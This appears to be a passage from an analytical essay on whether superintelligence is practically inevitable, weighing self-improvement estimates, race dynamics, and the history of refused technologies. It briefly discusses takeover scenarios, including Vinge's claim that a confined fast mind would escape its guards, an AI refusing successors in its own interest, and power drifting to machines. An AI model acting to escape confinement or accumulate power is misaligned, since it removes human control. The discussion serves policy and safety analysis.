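Here *r* is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Similarly, *e* measures how much research effort rises with AI capability, and *c* measures how much capability rises with efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score, and on that measure *c* is about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if *e* is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate, from what engineers say about how much AI helps them, that each point has added only about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

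At 9 per cent the product is about 0.6, so a 10 per cent gain in efficiency eventually brings a further gain of about 6 per cent, then one of about 3.5 per cent, and so on. This is close to the case of diminishing returns that Chalmers described in 2010. On these figures, AI is speeding up its own development, but the process would fade without more people, money and computing power from outside.

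The figures are very uncertain, as Cunningham and colleagues stress. The tripling of efficiency they use comes from a 2024 estimate for one stage of training. They also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. If that figure is used and nothing else changes, *r* roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent would already be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort did grow faster, the return on it is lower and the threshold rises again.

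The 9 per cent figure is no more certain. Technical workers surveyed by METR said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 for its model Claude Mythos Preview. People may misjudge their own productivity, and coding faster doesn't make a researcher equally faster at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these effects hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. They conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet but might in the near future.

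Fast progress would not show that the threshold had been crossed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition, in which an improvement must add more to future research than the growing difficulty of research takes away. In his basic model, spending more speeds up a company's progress but does not change this balance. A company could also cross the threshold while progress still looked ordinary, because the effect builds up over successive generations of models, each of which takes time to develop.

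METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with research. Such a doubling could happen well below the threshold. If each gain eventually leads to further gains 0.6 times its size, total progress is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times what outside effort alone would achieve. METR's finding is good evidence that AI progress speeds up further progress, but it isn't evidence that this process can sustain itself.

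Looking at only one company can also make the estimate too low. In an invented example, each of two laboratories recovers 0.6 of any gain through its own research and another 0.5 by learning from the other. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they recover 1.1 of any gain. Burtsev shows that an industry can cross the threshold this way even when no single company has.

Crossing it would still not guarantee superintelligence. Burtsev argues that a period of acceleration can end as research gets harder, at least until someone finds a new approach. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations if AI improves some parts of model training much more than others. If one part of the software already runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, no researcher, human or machine, can more than double that part's efficiency.

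The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at other work. Chalmers allowed for this. His argument needs some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that people care about and that rise along with it, but it doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. He thought the second condition was open to question, but suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make the result interesting. Cunningham and colleagues show how the first condition could hold while the second failed. Machines would then surpass us at programming, as many already do, but whether they would surpass us more generally would remain undecided.

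### What counts as a defeater

The condition "absent defeaters" can seem to make the argument impossible to refute. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in New York, reduced it to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)" in a commentary published by IEET, a technology think tank.

This charge does not apply to the written version, because Chalmers counts as a defeater only what stops systems from using an ability they already have. If returns diminish too quickly, machines never have the ability to produce superintelligence, and his forecast is false. If they have the ability but a nuclear war destroys the laboratories, or a government bans the research, the forecast is still true even though superintelligence never arrives. He admits that resource shortages are hard to classify, because they might prevent the use of an ability or might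 mean that it never existed. Thorstad's physical constraints are hard to classify for the same reason.

Being able to do something does not ensure that one will do it, so Chalmers assumes that anyone who is able to do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are favourable. That is reasonable, but all the evidence about brains, algorithms and returns on research bears only on what people and machines will be able to do. He leaves open whether they will want to and whether circumstances will let them.

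Jesse Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objects that the argument proves "both too much and too little". He reasons that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably appeared already, and superintelligent beings have created many simulated worlds. Simulated people would then far outnumber everyone else, so we are probably simulated. Our creators would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them. Chalmers replies that such beings would probably run millions of simulations unwatched and collect the results at the end. They might also know how to contain anything dangerous, and so have no reason to destroy us. Neither philosopher has evidence about how such beings would behave, so their exchange does little to strengthen or weaken the forecast.

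Prinz's more ordinary suggestion shows the argument's limits better. He thinks disease, environmental destruction or weapons may wipe us out before we build superintelligence. Chalmers answers "perhaps so, perhaps not", and says he is happy with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity if there are no defeaters. He can therefore concede that we may all die first without giving up any of his argument.

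Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, which means that someone doesn't want to build more intelligent machines or stops others from doing so. Most people might turn against AI+ as it came closer, and governments might use laws, money or armies to prevent it. Machines might also refuse to build successors, either because their designers had made them unwilling or because an AI+ saw that a more intelligent rival wasn't in its interests. A single AI+ that badly wanted to create a successor could be enough to overcome this reluctance, but probably only if it came first, because other AI+ systems might be able to restrain a later one.

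He doubts that such prevention could last forever. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Their answer is a prediction about governments, which computer science can't confirm.

The condition that there are no defeaters can make more difference to the forecast than all the technical arguments together. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that superintelligence will arrive within three centuries if there are no defeaters. If they think there is an 80 per cent chance of no defeaters, they should put the chance of superintelligence arriving in that period without defeaters at 72 per cent. If they think the chance of no defeaters is 20 per cent, the result is 18 per cent. Two people can agree about everything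 in the last three parts of this argument and still differ by that much, because they expect different things of governments and voters.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture leaves less room for choice. He proposes that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. On this view, if superintelligence is such a capability, only a general end to development would prevent it. The conjecture doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, so it can't settle the dispute about diminishing returns.

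Suppose a world permanently bans superintelligence but goes on developing medicines, batteries and spacecraft. Chalmers's forecast survives, because the ban counts as a defeater. But the ban is a counterexample to Bostrom's conjecture, since development has continued and people still haven't obtained an important capability that they could have had. Counting the ban as a way for development to "effectively cease" would rescue the conjecture, but it would then mean little more than that people will eventually obtain whatever they don't stop themselves from pursuing.

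On the stronger reading, the conjecture implies that no society or group of societies can refuse an important technology forever while developing others. People have refused valuable technologies for long periods, but these cases cannot refute the conjecture, because any refusal that has lasted so far may still end. The conjecture is also of little help to a government deciding whether to attempt a ban on superintelligence, because it would be true even if the ban held for a thousand years and then failed.

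## The argument that competition makes stopping impossible

Chalmers allows that people might decide against building superintelligence and prevent others from building it. Vinge thought they couldn't prevent it, even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a country that forbids such an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

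His reason applies to a country that stops alone, but he concludes that all governments together would fail, which is what practical inevitability requires. The case for practical inevitability therefore depends on whether anything can show that governments would fail even if they acted together.

### Why Vinge expected a ban to fail

Research can reach superintelligence without anyone wanting it, because every step brings an advantage. Companies and armies only have to want slightly better automation than they have now. A government that wanted to stop the process early would therefore have to forbid products that people found useful and harmless.

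Besides AI, Vinge also listed computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close connections between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain as routes to minds greater than ours. He called the use of computers to make people more capable "intelligence amplification", and observed that its developers mostly didn't recognise it for what it was. A ban on AI research would leave these routes open, but it could still delay the arrival of such minds by a long time if the remaining routes were slower. So far, engineers have made much faster progress with AI than with brain implants.

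Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using only their results. Vinge replied that a mind running a million times faster than its guards would find a way out. He argued that building rules into the machine wouldn't help either, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous versions without them.

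Yet he believed people could still make a better outcome more likely by setting the initial conditions. He had hoped intelligence amplification would be a safer path than AI, but ended up unsure. Enhancing individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and a machine designed from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced human, whose ancestors had competed to the death for millions of years.

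The two views are hard to reconcile. If competition leads developers to reject every safety rule that makes a machine less capable, it should also lead them to reject any choice of initial conditions that does so. People could then shape the outcome only through choices that barely reduced a machine's capability, or through choices that reduced it more but that all developers made together. If developers could all agree to a safety rule that made their machines much less capable, they might also be able to agree to stop.

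### A race between two rivals

A simple game shows what Vinge's argument requires. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Each outcome has two numbers, the first for how good it is for A and the second for how good it is for B, and higher numbers are better.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

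If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. So both build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had built. This can happen even if neither country is greedy or foolish. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose instead that nobody can control a superintelligence, so both countries lose everything if either builds one.

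| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A builds** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Now A loses by building if B refrains, and gains nothing by building if B builds. A no longer has an incentive to build, although the countries are as competitive as before. If building costs any money, A does better to refrain whatever B does.

Real governments would be somewhere in between, because nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Suppose each project has an independent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both countries with 0, and that otherwise the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. A's average payoffs are then as follows.

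| Chance of disaster per project | B refrains, A refrains | B refrains, A builds | B builds, A refrains | B builds, A builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| 40% | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

At 10 per cent, A should build whatever B does. At 60 per cent, it should refrain whatever B does. At 40 per cent, it should do what it expects B to do. It would prefer that neither built, but if B is going to build anyway, A already faces B's risk and may as well build too. A's best choice changes at 25 and 50 per cent with these payoffs, and other payoffs would move those thresholds.

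The governments Vinge imagines are in deadly fear of the singularity, so they presumably think the chance of disaster is high. His argument is weakest in this case, because frightened governments have the most to gain from stopping together. He could reply that they would fear defeat as much as disaster. If A gets 0 whenever B alone builds, then A should build if B does, however dangerous that is. But if B refrains, A should still refrain when the chance of disaster is above 25 per cent, so each country needs a way to be sure that the other will refrain.

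Agreeing to stop would be difficult, especially if the countries disagree about the danger. If country A puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and country B puts it at 40, A will build regardless and B will build because A does, so the less worried country decides for both. Secrecy is another problem. If the countries faced the same choice every year and could see what the other was doing, one that broke an agreement would gain 1 point in the first year and lose 1 in every later year, once the other had started building too. Those later losses would ordinarily be a good reason to keep the agreement, but not if the first superintelligence brings a victory so decisive that the winner never faces them.

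### "Our rivals would continue"

Chalmers was told at West Point that stopping would only help a foreign power. That answer makes sense if the American government puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and wants to build anyway, but it makes just as much sense if the government puts the chance at 40 per cent and would rather nobody built, but expects the foreign power to do so.

Officers in the rival country could give the same answer about the United States, and both groups could be right. Each country would continue as long as the other did, but would stop if it could be sure the other had stopped. So when a government or company says its rivals would continue, it may be right about what would happen if it stopped alone, but that is poor evidence about what the rivals would do if they could verify that the others had stopped.

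Claims about rivals can also create some of the pressure they describe. The political scientist Allan Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025 that warnings of losing a strategic position to an adversary can be "very motivating" in domestic politics. Dafoe was then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race, but he was speaking about countries in general and made no prediction about what DeepMind's competitors would do.

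### How rivalry selects technologies

Dafoe has the best-developed account of why restraint fails over long periods, which he published as an academic in 2015. By then, historians and sociologists of technology had rejected "technological determinism", the view that technology develops by its own logic and carries society along with it. They had studied how particular people designed particular machines, and found choices and dead ends everywhere.

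Dafoe thinks the critics of determinism were right about the details but missed the larger pattern. He compares them to scientists who explain waves by the wind and by thrown stones, and who dismiss a colleague who says that the sea rises when the Moon is overhead. The colleague has found something real but needs a mechanism to explain it. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism in the history of technology. Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. One critic had said that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe told Wiblin that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

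Competition can exert pressure without being visible. Wars are rare, but people anticipate them and adapt in advance, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. Research on whole countries also supports this. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that states adopt new technology faster when competition among them is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. But most of the technology states use comes from abroad, so this is mainly evidence about how existing inventions spread.

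Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa regime, which ruled for about 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. In his telling, Japan eventually lost the technology. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, which could move against the wind, and showed what their cannon could do to the shore. The Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships when he returned, and he said he would bring more. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

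The example supports Dafoe, but it also shows that his mechanism depends on rivals being able to threaten the country that abstains. Japan could refuse guns for so long partly because, as Wiblin pointed out, it is an island and hard to invade. On the open steppe, its neighbours would have forced it to adopt them much sooner. A rival did end the refusal, as Dafoe's account predicts, but only after around two centuries, and a government that could delay superintelligence for that long would probably consider its policy a success.

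Perry's ships also existed when he made his threat, so Japan had to catch up with a country that was ahead of it. Nobody yet has a superintelligence with which to threaten those who refuse to build one, and nobody would if every country with the means to build one refrained. Governments may race because they expect a rival to have one soon, but that expectation can be mistaken, and they can change it by talking to and inspecting each other.

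Dafoe himself also says that the account explains long-run trends much better than it explains what one company or parliament does this year. He accepts that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era and that countries now share more of their culture, but he thinks the pressure remains. A less efficient choice also takes time to become too expensive. Britain kept its small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its local democracy, until they cost too much to keep, and then built a national grid.

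Competition spreads a technology because it benefits whoever adopts it, and this is the argument's most important limit when applied to superintelligence. Guns and steamships worked as their owners intended. If the first country to build a superintelligence loses control of it, that country gains no advantage for others to copy. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe placed selection by the environment above military and economic competition, because a society can defeat all its rivals and still ruin the surroundings it depends on. A country that won the race with a machine it couldn't control would be in a similar position. Countries could still make this mistake, and because selection works by removing those who make mistakes, it wouldn't help if the first one removed everybody.

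### When several people invent the same thing

Scientists who are asked to abandon a dangerous project often reply that someone else will do it anyway. The history of invention offers some support for this. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, and Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen. They also counted six men who claimed to have been the first to apply electricity to the railway, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

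Their explanation is that inventors mostly combine things that already exist, so once the parts are available, several people are likely to see how they fit together. Dafoe thinks AI has developed this way. He told Wiblin that researchers had long known how to train neural networks, but the method had little effect while computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap enough, any doctoral student could experiment with such networks, so somebody would soon have found out how useful they were. A breakthrough therefore can't come before people can afford the computing, and is unlikely to come long after.

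A list of this kind can't show how often independent discovery happens. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy objects that such lists prove only that it is possible, because their compilers didn't survey all discoveries, including those that only one person made. Ogburn himself thought that people had probably invented the wheel only once, although people everywhere had loads to move. But a list may also leave out many inventions that would have had a second inventor if news of the first hadn't spread, because nobody has any reason to reinvent something they already know about.

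Even if independent invention is common, that shows only that an invention can still be made without a particular inventor. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 20 per cent chance of making a certain discovery within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If one laboratory gives up, the chance falls only to 87 per cent, so its director can truthfully say that giving up would make little difference. If eight give up, the chance falls to 36 per cent, and if all ten do, it falls to zero. Each of the ten directors could correctly give this excuse, even though together they could prevent the discovery.

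The number of laboratories matters too. If one of only two laboratories had withdrawn, the chance would have fallen from 36 to 20 per cent. Building the most capable AI models now takes far more money than a doctoral student has, so fewer groups can do it than could experiment with early neural networks. Each group has more influence over the timing than one inventor among many would have.

The sociologist Robert Merton stated the conditions more carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. A prohibition can't easily erase knowledge, but it can reduce the number of people working on a problem and their funding. The inventors Ogburn and Thomas listed were mostly free to work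 on whatever they liked, so the list is poor evidence about what happens when governments agree to stop a line of research.

### Sutton's four steps

Whether anyone could arrange for all the laboratories to stop is where the computer scientist Richard Sutton begins. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a four-step argument for the inevitability of succession in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

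1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that control will pass to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. He gave no date, so he claimed only that this will inevitably happen at some point, and a world run by augmented humans would satisfy the claim. He said the outcome could be good or bad, though he encourages people to welcome it. He described the four steps as "clear and sure to happen" without giving evidence for each, and Patel agreed with all of them.

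Sutton is right that there is no world authority today. But preventing superintelligence would require agreement on only one subject, not on how to run the world, and only among the governments that have power over the few organisations able to build it. Countries that disagree about nearly everything else can sometimes manage that. He would also need to show that they couldn't do so here, or that any agreement would eventually break down. Because he sets no deadline, a breakdown centuries from now would be enough for his claim, but it wouldn't show that trying to stop is pointless today.

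There is some evidence for the prediction that researchers will work out how intelligence works, because brains exist and science has explained many things that once seemed mysterious. But the prediction also assumes that people will let the research continue, which is the point in dispute. The step to superintelligence combines a technical claim with a claim about motives. There are good reasons to think that engineers could go beyond the human level if they reached it. But Sutton assumes, from the absence of a common authority, that they would all want to or that nobody could stop those who did.

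The claim that the most intelligent things gain power is the least secure of the four. In its favour, humans dominate animals that are stronger and faster than we are. Among humans, though, intelligence and power are much less closely linked. Sutton remarked in the same conversation that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and few would say that those who do control them are the most intelligent people alive. The gap between superintelligence and us might be more like the gap between humans and other animals than the gap between one person and another. But if people kept control of it, its intelligence would add to its owners' power.

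Competition might still transfer power to machines, even if no machine sought it. If companies that let machines make their decisions did better than companies that didn't, the others would have to follow or go out of business, and the same pressure could affect armies and governments. People would then hand over control a little at a time, each for a sensible reason. This would be Dafoe's mechanism, and it has the same limit, which is that handing over control must benefit those who do it, at least for long enough that the others feel they have to do the same.

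## The argument that it is a choice, and the record of technologies refused

Machines can gain power through competition only if people first build them, and building them takes deliberate work. Unlike a volcanic eruption, the training of an AI model stops if the company stops paying for chips and electricity. Some writers conclude that building superintelligence is a choice, and that people who call it inevitable are only predicting that others will keep choosing to build it. These writers can point to many technologies that people could have had but refused.

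### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for stopping in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired (2000). He expected human-level computing power by about 2030, and thought that a robot able to build improved copies of itself would soon follow. He was equally worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which means building machines from individual molecules. All three technologies could produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident might spread around the world.

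Drexler had proposed defending the biosphere with an immune system of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy thought such a system might attack the biosphere itself. He saw only one realistic alternative, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. The government had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so developing them would help arm its enemies. A purely selfish government could accept this reasoning. The same reasoning would apply to AI if the first country to build a dangerous system couldn't keep others from stealing or copying it.

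Joy expected verification to be difficult but possible. Verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles permitted work. He thought nuclear weapons had been an easy case, because inspectors can detect radioactivity and bomb tests. Companies would develop the new technologies for ordinary customers, so inspectors would need access to commercial secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

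The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Kurzweil asked whether we should tell millions of cancer patients that we were cancelling new treatments because someone might misuse the technology. His objection is a serious one to giving up genetic engineering, but it is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave researchers free to use less capable AI in medicine. Patients might still lose cures that only a superintelligence could find.

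### A few firms in two countries

Joy feared technologies that small groups could use with little more than knowledge. Borretti points out in *On Inevitability* that AI has developed differently, and that no individual is about to run a superintelligence on a laptop. By his count, only two companies lead the field, both in the same city, and they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. The few people with the necessary skills move between the same employers, and everyone has adopted the same methods in the same order. Only the United States and China are competing. Borretti asks how something so centralized can be inevitable.

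He thinks it would once have been much easier to argue that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them, and even North Korea, a small and poor country, built one. If governments could limit the spread of a weapon North Korea can afford, they should find it easier to stop something only the two largest economies can attempt.

Two is too low a count of companies, since others such as Google also train some of the most capable models. The number is still small, but it may grow. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a training run that costs $100 billion today would cost about $410 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. A ban based on computing power would therefore have to become stricter every year or also cover research on algorithms, which would mean restricting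 knowledge, as Joy proposed. But researchers need large computers to test many of their ideas, so limiting computing power would also slow the improvement of algorithms.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also leaves out that countries that already had the bomb did much of the work of stopping its spread. They benefited from doing so, because every new nuclear power would have weakened their position. To prevent superintelligence, the United States and China would have to restrain themselves. Borretti replies that if Americans can understand why building it would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither government wants to destroy itself. This is a good reply if both governments come to share his view of the danger.

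Borretti disagrees with those who say that superintelligence is too valuable for anyone to forgo. He says rich countries already block or delay many valuable things, including harmless ones such as houses, and can certainly regulate something this dangerous. He also rejects the claim that history has a set direction. He argues that the trends cited as evidence for superintelligence would support other futures equally well, such as one in which people upload their minds, and that these futures are mutually exclusive.

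### Slowing down without stopping forever

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, noticed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who worried about AI often treated any pressure to build it as irresistible and any temporary pause as worthless. She considers this a bad mental habit, because real pressures have limited strength and a temporary pause, such as one of ten years, still has value.

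She points out that nobody makes machines for spreading caviar on roads, because nobody would gain from them. She thinks a superintelligence that would probably destroy its builders is just as useless, though people might still build it by mistake or because they expected the benefits to come before the harm.

Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even when a technology is valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. This was neglect, and nobody is neglecting AI now. A closer parallel is vaccines against strep A bacteria. The American drug regulator banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

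She also doubts that slowing AI would need a world government. Researchers could agree on when to pause, funders could move their money to safer projects, and chip makers could choose their customers. She isn't sure that any particular measure is a good idea, but thinks the first guess about whether to slow down should be "probably".

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, and even hopes for it, could sign the statement without contradiction.

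### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons is much harder to invade or coerce, so many governments have wanted them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Sweden worked towards a bomb after the Second World War and gave up around the end of the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today.

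The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave these refusals legal force, and international inspectors check that its members don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian reactors. American pressure and promises of protection also helped, since an ally that trusted such a promise had less need of its own bomb. Some refusals have lasted more than half a century. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever joining the treaty, and North Korea joined but later withdrew, then tested a bomb in 2006.

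This record is impressive, but the countries in it refused a weapon that others already had. The physicists at Los Alamos could have stopped before anyone had a bomb, and they went on. Joy recounts that after Germany surrendered, some of them felt that the work should perhaps end, since they had begun it for fear of a German bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued for continuing so that the United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy suspects that they went on simply because the project had gained too much momentum, with the first test almost ready.

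Maas also lists weapons that the leading powers gave up themselves. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. But these countries already had bombs that could destroy any city, so they gave up little, whereas a superintelligence might give its owner an advantage that no existing weapon provides.

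### Biological weapons

Biological weapons can kill people over a wide area at much lower cost than nuclear weapons. The United States had been developing biological weapons for more than two decades when President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons for every country that joined, but did not provide for routine inspections.

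The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the violation only in 1992. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites this programme as its best example of what governments will do in secret when they think they can get away with it.

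The American refusal has nevertheless lasted for more than 50 years, and the United States didn't restart its programme when it began to suspect that the Soviets had one. That counts against the view that a great power must copy whatever its rival builds. Refusing was easier for a country that could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would also have to be much stricter, because the world survived a secret germ programme that lasted about two decades but might not survive a single secret superintelligence.

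### Germline editing

Editing the genes of a human embryo affects every cell of the resulting child, and the changes can pass to later generations. Parents could use this to spare their children an inherited disease or perhaps to give them advantages, and a country could hope for a healthier and more capable population. Yet Grace notes that countries have barely pursued embryo editing, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Dozens of countries prohibit it, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for trials.

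The refusal to create gene-edited babies lasted about six years after scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. For years afterwards nobody else announced such a birth, but by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

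Borretti's argument would lead us to expect a poor record of restraint in embryo editing, since a small laboratory can do it. Strong disapproval within a profession seems able to hold back even a cheap technology, at least for a time. But there has been little incentive to edit embryos so far. Parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually test several embryos and choose a healthy one, and traits such as intelligence depend on so many genes that nobody knows how to improve them safely.

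### Nuclear power

Nuclear power stations produce electricity without the smoke that makes coal deadly. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries that rejected or restricted them lost between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy soon closed its last reactors. Germany decided to close its reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, and had closed them all by 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but according to AI Impacts, safety oversight made the plants about ten times as expensive to build.

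Governments can easily enforce restrictions on nuclear power, because nobody can build a power station unnoticed. Regulators have good reason to be strict, since the public blames them if they approve something that goes wrong but hardly notices what it loses when they refuse. The restrictions also left engineers with fewer plants to build, so they learned less about building them cheaply and safely, and nuclear power remained expensive.

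Italy's refusal of nuclear power has lasted nearly four decades, but neighbouring France built dozens of reactors and sells electricity to Italy. The countries that refused may not have been very tempted, because much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no company can charge for. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Companies have a more direct incentive to build better AI models, since they can sell a model the same week they build it.

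### How often do people refuse?

A list of refused technologies can't show how often people refuse a technology, because nobody has counted the ones that people considered and then built. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which, he says, still need much more analysis. 160 refusals would be 80 per cent of the total if people had seriously considered only 200 tempting technologies, but 1 per cent if they had considered 16,000.

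Some of the cases may not be refusals. Maas writes that electric cars lost ground in America after the 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much further on a tank than electric cars could on a charge. He also includes an American military programme to develop "machines that think", which the government ended in the early 1990s. The programme had fallen far short of its goals, so the government seems to have acted more out of disappointment with the results than out of restraint.

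AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. Its researchers have investigated three cases: nuclear power, artificially cooling the planet, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They list eleven other plausible cases that they have not studied.

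There is also a bias in the other direction, so a complete list might be much longer than Maas's. He argues that people remember the weapons that countries built, while those they only planned end up in footnotes or leave no record. When a government gives something up, people later tend to assume that it would never have worked.

Nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence because we know roughly how many there were. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons. If all ten are among the 31 to 38 programmes, then between 68 and 74 per cent never produced a bomb. But a high rate of refusal doesn't help much if there are many potential builders and one is enough to cause a disaster. If 35 countries each had an independent 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse would be about four in a million, compared with 49 per cent for two countries. Real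 decisions aren't independent, since countries watch one another and sign treaties, but the difference shows why Borretti is right to care about how few countries could build a superintelligence.

### Is AI harder to refuse?

Maas is far from sure that restraint would work for AI. Governments have found it easier to abandon a technology on their own when development was long and uncertain and brought no profit along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. But AI developers can sell each improved model, and several companies compete to do so. Many people dislike AI but still use it.

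AI Impacts adds that climate scientists discouraged research on artificially cooling the planet by making the subject taboo when few people worked on it, but thousands of researchers have already built careers in AI. Inspectors may also find it hard to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. If a single system could endanger everyone, a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough.

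These are reasons to expect an attempt to fail or to cost a great deal. They don't establish practical inevitability, which would mean that the two governments couldn't succeed even if they both wanted to.

### What a delay can refute

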